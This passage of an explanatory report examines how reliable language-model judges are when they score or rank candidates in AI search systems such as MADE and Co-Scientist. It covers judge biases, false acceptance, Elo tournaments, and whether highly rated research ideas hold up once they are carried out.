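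If a judge's scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, best-of-N selection using that judge achieves a fraction r of the gain that an exact evaluator would give. A correlation of 0.66 would give about two-thirds of that gain. The MatPlotBench gain is therefore probably partly real, although none of these studies tested charts that a search had already selected for high scores.

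The paper's headline claim, that MADE beats the strongest baseline by over 50%, comes from DevAI. That baseline, the open-source coding system GPT-Pilot, met 39.89% of the requirements, and MADE met 22 percentage points more. The best of the first four candidates was already almost nine points ahead of GPT-Pilot before any evolution.

The baseline figure came from an AI judge. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced DevAI and compared several ways of grading GPT-Pilot's projects. A judge that could open the project's files found 39.89% of requirements met, the figure that Zhao and colleagues use. A plain language-model judge found 4.09%. Three human experts discussed their differences and agreed on 28.96%. The judge with file access therefore differed from the experts by about 11 points, nearly as much as the 13.4 points MADE gained through evolution. But on another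 system, OpenHands, it was off by only about 2 points.

The number of fully solved projects fell from two to one, which is too small a change to count as a decline. Any drop is still odd, because MADE keeps its best candidates unchanged and stops when one meets every requirement, so with an exact evaluator it could never lose a project it had already solved. Unless the two figures come from separate runs, the judge used in the search and the final evaluation must have given different results for at least one project. The gap between fitness and the number of solved projects is less surprising, because fitness is the share of requirements met, and many projects can improve from four requirements out of six to five without any of them being finished.

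The MADE results show that a judge can steer a short search toward candidates that language models grade more highly. Showing that evolution works without an exact evaluator would require people to grade the final candidates, and Zhao and colleagues report no human grades. Human grading is feasible for a benchmark of this size, since Zhuge and colleagues' experts spent 86.5 hours in total grading three systems on all 55 projects.

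### What written feedback adds

When Zhao and colleagues gave the creator the numerical score without the written feedback, MADE's result on MatPlotBench fell from 59.85 to 54.30. The feedback thus accounts for 5.55 of the 13.65 points MADE gained over a single attempt. The paper gives no margin of error for either result.

Criticism can also make a good candidate worse. Yang (2026), in *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts*, studied a system that draws a chart, has a model criticise the picture, and revises the code. Yang compared the usual critic, which wrote free-form advice, with one that had to describe the chart and list what was already correct before giving instructions for changes. On MatPlotBench, the structured critic raised the average score by 8.4 points with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the gains were about one point or less, too small to distinguish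 from zero.

The benefit was concentrated in charts that started out badly. With GPT-5.4-mini, charts with initial scores between 20 and 40 gained 8.5 points, while better ones got slightly worse. Yang examined 17 charts that had become worse and attributed 13 of the failures mainly to the revision, often because a small remark about style had led the model to rewrite code that already worked. The critic's misreading of the picture was the main fault in only three. Yang also tried letting the critic decline to revise. This protected some good charts, but the losses on bad charts were larger, because the critic sometimes accepted a chart that looked plausible but had the wrong structure.

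An evolutionary search is better protected against harmful revisions than a single chain of revisions, because the parent stays in the pool and can be selected over a worse child. But this works only if the judge scores the child lower. When the same model writes the criticism and assigns the score, it may score a child higher for following the model's own bad advice. Yang's scores also came from language models, so they do not rule this out.

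### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

Zhao and colleagues defend their judge by showing that it is stable. They had it score charts repeatedly with its randomness turned up, and then score charts to which they had added visual noise and changes of size. They report intraclass correlations of 0.895 and 0.933. With the earlier notation, in which a score is the sum of target quality q, a recurring error b and a random error e, this statistic is

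ICC = Var(q + b) / (Var(q + b) + Var(e)).

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between charts rather than between repeated scores of the same chart. The numerator includes the recurring error b as well as quality, so b counts as signal. A judge that graded charts only by how much blue they contained would have an intraclass correlation close to 1.

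The figures therefore establish reliability, which is how closely repeated scores of the same candidate agree, but not validity, which is how closely the scores follow target quality. Noise limits validity by weakening the correlation between scores and target quality, but even perfectly consistent scores can be unrelated to that quality.

Even the reliability may fall during a search. The intraclass correlation depends on how much the charts differ, and surviving candidates tend to resemble one another later in a search. If their scores spread only half as widely while the random error stays the same, an intraclass correlation of 0.895 falls to 0.68. The reported correlations and p-values also imply that there were only about fifteen charts.

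Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge's scores varied least for the charts it rated highest, and they count this in its favour. Scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary, so some of this consistency would appear with any judge. A judge that consistently overrated these charts would also give them steady scores.

Measurements on other judges show that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest test-retest reliability among the models tested for it, at 0.992. But when it compared pairs of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Its agreement with the correct verdicts on an objective benchmark was 0.289, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Validity also depended on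 the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 at matching human preferences but twentieth at identifying correct answers, so a judge validated on one kind of candidate needs a new check before it scores another.

A judge can also be stable because it overlooks real changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how well judges ignored edits that shouldn't affect a verdict and how well they responded to edits that should. The steadiest judges scored 0.945 on the first measure and 0.319 on the second. They tended to notice edits that broadened a claim but largely missed edits that made it more definite. Such a judge would give a search little reward for correcting an overconfident research proposal.

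*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that researchers have studied the reliability of language-model judges extensively and their validity much less. It also warns that a judge's explanations often sound coherent even when they are wrong, which makes the judge look more valid than it is.

### Measured biases

A bias is a recurring error tied to an identifiable feature of the candidate or of how it is presented to the judge. Position bias, a preference for whichever answer appears first or second, arises only when a judge is given several candidates together. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured it by swapping two answers and counting how many more verdicts changed than when the same question was repeated without the swap. The excess was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for gpt-4o, both judges from 2024, but at most 6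 for five judges released in 2026. Norman and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same company. Expressed as the favoured position's share of wins, the bias was 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.5% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Length bias has changed direction. Older judges tended to favour longer answers, but across Norman and colleagues' 21 models the correlation between extra length and winning was never above 0.011. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five of their 2026 judges marked down a better answer when it was padded. These judges changed their verdicts even though the padded answer was supposed to remain the better one, but marking down padding may still be good judgment. Someone running a search who guards against candidates growing longer could now find them becoming too short.

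Tone still strongly affects judges' verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and it affected the ordinary 2026 judges about as much. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect. In several tests, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the questions without changing the verdict. Such shifts would mislead a search that ranks candidates by probability.

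Judges also favour their own model family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank unlabelled answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked them. Seven of the eight still preferred their own answers when the researchers removed the rubric.

Language-model judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on yes-or-no requirements, the format MADE uses, that a program could also check. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. The bias was weaker than when judges compared two answers, and a majority vote among five model families only partly reduced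 it. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points.

In a search with a single creator, such a preference does not harm the search if it raises every candidate's score equally, though it still distorts comparisons with systems built on other models. If the judge actually gives higher scores to a familiar style, the search can drift toward that style, because some candidates will have more of it than others. MADE's creator and judge both came from OpenAI, so either effect is possible there.

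### False acceptance

Leniency, the tendency to accept bad candidates, is the bias that most directly weakens a filter or a yes-or-no rubric. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. People had already marked much of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A filter with those rates would reduce the share of bad items from 7.5% to about 6%.

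The same rates would badly blur a rubric. If a judge passes 96% of the requirements that a candidate meets and 75% of those it fails, the average score is

0.75 + 0.21 × (true share of requirements met).

A candidate that meets five of ten requirements then scores 0.86 on average, and one that meets all ten scores 0.96. If the judge's errors are independent, the first candidate ties with or beats the second in about a third of comparisons. MADE's judge could have much better rejection rates, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure them.

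A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave a judge the official answer to each legal question it had to grade. Human graders found that it wrongly accepted only 0.90% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.80%, often because a correct answer lacked detail. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checking in model training and concluded that language-model checkers tend to accept too much, with some exceptions. The table restates these results as shares of the bad and the good outputs.

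| Judge and task | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 models, feedback on student programs | over 75% | under 4% | Jain and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same task | 46.5% | 16.2% | Jain and colleagues |
| Language-model checker, mathematics answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B, a trained scoring model, partly artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
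| Judge with official answers, legal questions | 3.2% | 15.0% | *Beyond Case Law* |

False acceptance is usually more dangerous to a search than false rejection, because a wrongly accepted candidate can become a parent and pass on its flaw. A wrong rejection wastes one attempt, and the creator can produce another candidate like it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, deliberately empty responses raised average false-acceptance rates to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for gpt-4o.

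Adding judges helps less than one would expect. In Jain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of all 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four models judged it invalid raised this to 30.9% with little loss of valid feedback, but choosing that threshold required human labels. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites earlier tests in which language models caught far fewer real errors than people did, and combining one model's repeated verdicts did not help.

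Nearly all these rates come from fixed collections of outputs, but the outputs a judge scores change during a search. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If a judge also catches a smaller share of flaws as candidates improve during a search, testing it on the first generation will overstate the share it catches in the last.

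## Pairwise comparison and tournaments

Some systems that search for research ideas, such as Google's Co-Scientist, rank candidates with tournaments. A language-model judge compares pairs of candidates, and a formula turns the wins and losses into ratings. These systems use comparisons because the judge then only has to pick the better of two proposals, rather than decide what a 7 out of 10 means and keep to that standard for thousands of proposals.

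### Why comparing can be easier than grading

When several judges grade the same systems, they often put them in different orders. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with 350,000 judgments of answers that language-model systems had written. Let σ_s² be the variance between the systems' scores, and σ_sj² the variance that arises because judges disagree about particular systems. The reliability of a single judge's scores then cannot exceed

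σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²),

however many answers the judge reads. For six current judges grading from 0 to 5, this limit lay between 0.798 and 0.929, depending on the set of questions. When judges compared answers in pairs, in both orders, it rose to 0.986, though Anand measured that on only 11 systems.

This is still a measure of reliability, and a mistaken taste shared by all the judges would not lower it. Comparison also introduces position bias. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, more than the typical improvement that papers claim from such comparisons. Running every match in both orders cancels the average effect but doubles the number of comparisons.

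A judge that has to choose between two answers will name a winner even when they hardly differ, and a tournament counts that choice as a full win. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes two judges whose average grades for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, too little to be statistically significant. When the same judges had to choose between the answers, they still picked winners, and on many questions their choice changed when the comparison was repeated.

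Comparisons may also be easier to exploit than absolute scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested features that judges favour but that don't improve an answer. Adding them flipped the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% with absolute scores, probably because a small, irrelevant difference can decide a match between two candidates of similar quality. A search selects for any feature that wins matches, so it could drift toward such features faster with comparisons than with scores, even though comparisons are more reliable.

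### From wins to ratings

The usual way to turn match results into a scale is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each candidate i has a strength β_i, and the probability that it beats candidate j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

Given a table of results, a program finds the strengths under which those results would have been most likely. If W_ij is the number of times i beat j, the program maximizes the sum of W_ij × log P(i beats j) over all pairs. Adding 100 to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so the strengths have no natural zero and only describe how candidates compare with one another.

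The Elo system, which comes from chess, estimates the same kind of strength one match at a time. If A has the rating R_A and B has R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose A is rated 1400, its opponent is rated 1200, and K is 32. A's expected score E_A is 0.76, so A gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. If the ratings are right, A wins 76% of the time, and its gains and losses cancel out on average.

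Elo updates ratings after every match, so the order of the matches affects the final ratings. If A and B both start at 1200 and A wins the first match, their ratings become 1216 and 1184. If B then wins the second, it gains 17.5 points because it had the lower rating, and ends about 3 points ahead of A, although each has won once.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) shuffled sequences of 1,000 simulated matches to test how much match order affects Elo ratings. When one side won 60% of the time or more, the ratings were stable. When the sides were nearly equal, a single sequence could rank the weaker one higher, especially with a large K. The same happened with human verdicts on two language models that had won 51% and 49% of their matches. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orderings. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the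 results at once also removes the dependence on order. But neither remedy is complete in a search, because the early ratings have already influenced which candidates became parents and which pairs were compared.

### How many matches a ranking needs

In a round-robin, every candidate plays every other, so n candidates need n(n − 1)/2 matches. A knockout needs only n − 1, since each match eliminates one candidate. A Swiss tournament eliminates no candidates and pairs those with similar records in each round. After about log₂ n rounds of n/2 matches each, at most one candidate is unbeaten.

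| Candidates | Round-robin | Knockout | Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 29 | 75 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | 5,000 |

Judging every pair in both orders doubles these figures. Grading each candidate once would take 30, 100 and 1,000 judgments.

A knockout needs few comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. In a knockout with 1,024 entrants, a candidate 200 Elo points better than all the others wins each match with probability 0.76. It has to win ten matches in a row, which happens only about 6% of the time. In a Swiss tournament, a candidate keeps playing after a loss and can recover.

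Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapted the Swiss tournament to rankings that keep growing. A new model first plays an opponent near the middle of the ranking, then a stronger one if it wins or a weaker one if it loses, as in a binary search. This places it among M models after about log₂ M opponents, and the resulting rankings agreed with human preferences almost exactly as well as round-robin rankings did. Each match averaged verdicts over a set of instructions, but a match between two research ideas may rest on a single verdict, which makes an early mistake in the search more likely.

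### Preferences that run in a circle

Bradley–Terry and Elo both give each candidate a single score, which assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Language-model judges sometimes violate this assumption. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three models, two at a time. When the models were far apart in quality, its preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) on 4% of the instructions. When all three were close, they did so on 8.5%. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models it compared. Tossing a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

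Position bias explains much of this, but GPT-4-Turbo still produced some circles when swapping the order of the answers changed none of its verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applies different criteria to different pairs, so that one answer wins on detail, another on clarity and a third on accuracy. Adding a checklist to the prompt reduced the circles slightly, while asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more circles. *ELSPR* (2025) instead removes non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges.

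Many small inconsistencies partly cancel when averaged. Xu and colleagues found no cycle in which each model beat the next when they compared 20 models over the whole set of instructions. But when they ranked the models by win rate against a single fixed opponent, using each of the 20 in turn as the opponent, only a fifth of the models kept the same rank throughout. A round-robin with Bradley–Terry ratings matched human rankings somewhat better than the fixed-opponent method, with a rank correlation of 96.4% compared with 95.0%.

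Circular preferences can make an evolutionary search appear to progress when it hasn't. Suppose each new candidate beats the one it came from, so that B replaces A and C replaces B. This looks like two improvements, but if the judge prefers A to C, the search has made no progress. The searcher can check for this by matching late candidates directly against early ones. The risk is greatest towards the end of a run, when the surviving candidates resemble one another, and that is also when Elo depends most on the order of matches.

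### How Co-Scientist runs its tournament

Co-Scientist takes a research goal in ordinary language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with proposed experiments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a version that runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A supervisor program divides the work among six agents, each of them a language model with its own prompts and tools:

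1. The generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. It may also simulate a debate among experts, or build a hypothesis from a chain of assumptions that could each be tested.
2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It first discards obvious failures, then searches for earlier work, and may break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check them separately.
3. The ranking agent runs the tournament. Every hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Top-ranked hypotheses meet in a simulated scientific debate of several turns, after which the agent names a winner. Lower-ranked ones get a single, shorter comparison.
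4. The proximity agent estimates how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can remove duplicates and arrange matches.
5. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones, for example by combining two of them, simplifying one or filling a gap with evidence from the literature. The originals stay in the pool, and each new version has to win its own matches.
6. The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates. The system adds its summary to the other agents' prompts, and at the end of the run this agent writes an overview for the scientist.

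The tournament is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and highly ranked ones. Pairing hypotheses of similar strength is useful because a match with a nearly certain result adds little information, but judges are least consistent on close matches. And if ideas about immune cells, for example, are mostly compared with each other, few matches connect their ratings to those of ideas about metabolism.

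The debates seem to improve the judging. In tests on questions with known answers, Gottweis and colleagues found that debate was more accurate than simple comparison at identifying the correct idea when both ideas had high ratings. It also nearly eliminated a bias towards whichever idea appeared second.

The sixth agent summarizes what wins and loses in this tournament, and the agents that write and review hypotheses read its summaries. A good criticism therefore spreads quickly. If one review finds that a proposed drug cannot reach the brain, later reviews will check for that problem. A mistaken preference can spread the same way. Gottweis and colleagues have the generation agent use the summaries selectively so that it does not fit its hypotheses too closely to past reviews.

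### What a rising Elo rating shows

Gottweis and colleagues used 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, to test whether longer runs give better hypotheses. They divided each run into ten equal slices of time and recorded the highest Elo rating in each slice and the average of the ten highest. Averaged over all goals, both measures rose from the early slices to the late ones. On 15 harder goals that experts had written, Co-Scientist's ratings eventually passed those of OpenAI's o1, other models and the experts' own best guesses, and showed no sign of levelling off.

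The curve shows that the ranking agent rated late hypotheses above early ones. The late hypotheses may have been better, or they may have been better suited to the ranking agent. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not optimize Elo directly and that the metric is "not based on independent ground truth". The system still selects for high Elo, because it builds new hypotheses from the highest-rated ones. The same kind of tournament that had shaped Co-Scientist's hypotheses also decided how they compared with the experts' guesses.

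A hypothesis's rating also depends on the other hypotheses in the pool. The winner of a match gains the points that the loser loses, so if newcomers always enter at 1200, the pool's average rating stays at 1200. Suppose ten equally good hypotheses have settled at 1200, and the system adds ten that are 200 points worse. After enough matches, the newcomers will be rated about 1100 and the first ten about 1300, even though the first ten have not changed. Conversely, if every hypothesis in the pool improved by the same amount, the ratings would not change. *DataTrace* (2026), which uses a related rating system for data-analysis agents, therefore treats ratings as comparable only when the tasks, tools, prompts, budget and starting ratings are the same.

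A fixed opponent solves the problem of the changing pool. Duan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization*, took 100 research questions from highly scored papers at a machine-learning conference and matched their system's hypotheses against the papers' abstracts. Over 12 rounds, the hypotheses' average rating rose by 116.3 points and ended 17.8 points above the abstracts. By the Elo formula, that lead means winning about 53% of matches. But the judge was still a language model, and its slight preference for the untested hypotheses may reflect how they were written more than what they were worth. Ideas with high ratings can also lose their lead once someone carries them out.

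Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's Elo ratings against known answers, using difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from the GPQA benchmark. They gave the system each question as a research goal. Answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. The ratings are therefore informative, at least on questions that have a settled answer. It is less certain that the evolution agent helps. On questions where a revised answer was rated highest, revision raised the share of correct answers from 70.9% to 75.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −2 to 11 percentage points.

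In a second test, closer to real research, Gottweis and colleagues took hypotheses from 200 recent biology papers and asked whether the system could rediscover them without access to the papers. They measured how well the reflection agent's reviews separated correct from incorrect ideas, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ordinary reviews scored 0.521, and reviews guided by the meta-review agent scored 0.597, which is still weak. This test evaluated the reviews rather than the tournament, but it suggests that success on multiple-choice questions does not carry over fully to new hypotheses.

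### What experts and laboratories found

Experts judged the results for 11 of the research goals they had written, without knowing which system had produced each output. They ranked Co-Scientist, o1 and two Gemini models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if the four systems were ranked at random. With only 11 goals, the standard error of that random average is about 0.34, so chance could easily produce the lead. Four language-model judges also preferred Co-Scientist, on all 15 goals, but their agreement is weak evidence because they may share biases. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions will require larger studies.

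In a separate exercise, nine cancer specialists gave mostly high ratings to 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for using existing drugs against new cancers. Another clinician had already removed the implausible proposals, so the ratings reflect the work of both the system and the clinician.

The laboratory tests are a much stronger outside assessment, because a cell culture's response doesn't depend on how appealing a hypothesis is. People also made important choices in these tests.

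| Problem | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia | Oncologists picked five drugs from the 30 top-ranked candidates | Three inhibited leukemia cells |
| Candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia | Experts reviewed the ranked list and selected the top three | One, KIRA6, inhibited the cells |
| Drug combinations for the same leukemia | Experts guided the system and set priorities for testing | Of seven combinations, five had a reinforcing effect in one cell line and three in another; two did so in both |
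| Treatment targets for liver fibrosis | Experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses | Drugs for two of the three targets reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue |
| How certain mobile genetic elements spread between bacterial species | Researchers set a question they had answered but not yet published | The top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding |

In the leukemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the research goal and about three hours reviewing the output and choosing candidates.

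The counts make some of these successes look broader than they are. KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a non-cancerous control line. But halving growth took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar in two of the other three leukemia lines, so the drug was less effective against them than against the control. Binimetinib, one of the three successful existing drugs, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients. Gottweis and colleagues propose it for patients at an earlier stage and describe the cell tests as a first check before more demanding studies. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly argues that such results support only a claim about candidates in cell cultures, in a process that experts guided, not a broader claim of discovery.

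These experiments also don't establish whether the Elo ranking is useful. Every drug in the first two tests came from near the top of the list, and nobody tested drugs from the bottom or a random selection from the middle. The three successes out of five could be due to the tournament, the generation agent's knowledge of the literature or the oncologists' judgment. A blind test of high- and low-ranked candidates from the same run would separate the tournament's effect from the other two. The bacterial case comes closest to showing that the ranking worked, because the matching hypothesis was at the top, but it covers only one question.

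### Using ratings to decide what to test next

A tournament can also do the more modest job of choosing which few hypotheses are worth an expensive test. CytoCoScientist, a biology system presented in November 2026, uses Elo this way. When a program can compute the score, as in removing noise from gene-expression data, the system uses that score. *CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also applies the system to open-ended problems with no such measure, including searching for molecular changes linked to death from sepsis.

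In the sepsis study, the system generated 30 hypotheses in its first round and 24 in its second. A language-model judge compared them in round-robin pairs, and the four with the highest Elo ratings in each round went on to an analysis of patient data. The ratings also helped decide which hypotheses to develop further, so errors in the judge's preferences could spread within a round, but the conclusions were based on the patient data.

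The data often did not support the top-ranked hypotheses. The top hypothesis of the first round concerned patients with low levels of the protein APOA1 and high levels of two inflammatory proteins. In two groups of patients, the inflammatory proteins could be high even when APOA1 was relatively normal. This showed that low APOA1 was not necessary for the pattern, but it did not establish the cause that the hypothesis proposed. The difference predicted by another first-round hypothesis was positive in one group of patients and negative in another. For a third hypothesis, only two pairs of patients were similar enough to compare.

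After a review of these problems, the system switched from single blood samples to changes within the same patient over a week. The new top-ranked hypothesis predicted that certain lipids would recover less in patients who died. The difference had the predicted sign, but it reversed when the analysis left out one lipid. The result for the second-ranked hypothesis was in the opposite direction to its prediction. The third, about the amino acid phenylalanine, fitted the data better, but with 20 patients the uncertainty range included no difference. The tests did not establish a link with mortality for any of the four hypotheses.

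The system used its Elo ratings only to set priorities, so the judge's mistakes led to some wasted analyses. If it had reported the ratings as findings, it would have presented the lipid hypothesis as its best result. Huo and colleagues tested only eight of the 54 hypotheses, all of them highly ranked, so it is still unknown whether the tournament chose better than random selection would have. Analysing a few randomly chosen hypotheses alongside each top four would begin to answer that.

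## Research ideas before and after they are carried out

Testing whether a high rating predicts a good result requires carrying out many ideas that judges have already rated. Co-Scientist's laboratory tests covered only a few hypotheses from near the top of its list. A group at Stanford University ran a larger test in natural-language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models, where one researcher can try out an idea within a few months. The group had experts rate written proposals, then paid other researchers to carry out some of them.

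### Rating the proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 NLP researchers for one proposal each. It had to describe a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as coding, safety or factual accuracy. For every human proposal, they took one on the same topic from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. The agent worked in five steps:

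1. It searched for papers on the topic and kept the most relevant ones.
2. It wrote 4,000 short seed ideas per topic, with ten of the papers and the titles of its earlier ideas in the prompt.
3. A program removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200.
4. The model expanded these into full proposals.
5. It compared the proposals in pairs, in a Swiss tournament of five rounds, and the highest-ranked ones went to the reviewers.

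Generating more seed ideas would have added little, because each new batch contained a larger share of ideas the model had already proposed.

Si and colleagues tested the tournament's judge on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before using it. They rewrote the submissions as proposals and paired accepted ones with rejected ones, and the judge picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. But those submissions described finished experiments, so the test did not cover ideas that fail as soon as someone tries them. Si also picked 49 AI proposals by hand, and only 17 of them were among the tournament's choices.

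A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing their source. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas chosen by the tournament averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Feasibility, expected effectiveness and the overall score did not differ significantly. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot.

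Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When one half of them sorted the ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for ICLR submissions, whose reviewers could see results.

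Language models did no better at matching the experts. The best judge that Si and colleagues tried agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time. The automated reviewer from the AI Scientist, a system that produces whole research papers, agreed with them 43.3% of the time.

### Carrying the ideas out

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea drawn at random from their preferred topics. The researchers did not know whether a person or a model had proposed the idea. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the 43 projects, 24 based on AI ideas and 19 on human ones.

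| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ideas. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, leaving the human ideas slightly ahead. None of the final differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Several are significant if each review counts separately, but four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that readers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

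Within each group, the ratings of the proposals were poor predictors of how the projects turned out. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For the overall score, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.16 respectively, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was −0.32. If the true correlation for effectiveness were 0.17, picking the proposal with the highest expected effectiveness would give about a sixth of the gain from a perfect forecast. But with only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is consistent with true values from about −0.25 to 0.54. Each proposal also had only two to four reviewers, and disagreement among them weakens any measured correlation. The study was too small to tell whether expert ratings are moderately useful.

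### Why the AI ideas lost more

One possible cause is the winner's curse, because the AI ideas that were carried out may have had unusually generous first reviews. Although the assignment was random, the 24 AI ideas in the second study had an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas in the first study. If both differences were luck and vanished on the second review, the AI ideas would lose about 0.5 points and the human ideas would gain about 0.3. That would explain at most 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two changes, leaving about one point unexplained.

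The tournament could also have contributed by favoring proposals that suited a taste its judge shared with the human reviewers. It picked the AI proposals from about 200 per topic, whereas each person submitted a single idea. If the judge and the reviewers both liked ambitious-sounding methods, for example, the tournament would have selected the proposals that sounded most ambitious. Random errors by the judge would not have influenced the reviewers in this way. As with Co-Scientist, nobody tested lower-ranked ideas, so the tournament's effect is hard to separate from the way the model writes proposals in general.

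Reviewers also applied stricter standards to finished projects. They often criticised the experiments and the missing comparisons with other methods, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned. This probably explains why the overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.63 points while their other scores hardly changed. It does not explain why the overall score of the AI ideas fell three times as much, unless they had more of the weaknesses that show only in a finished project.

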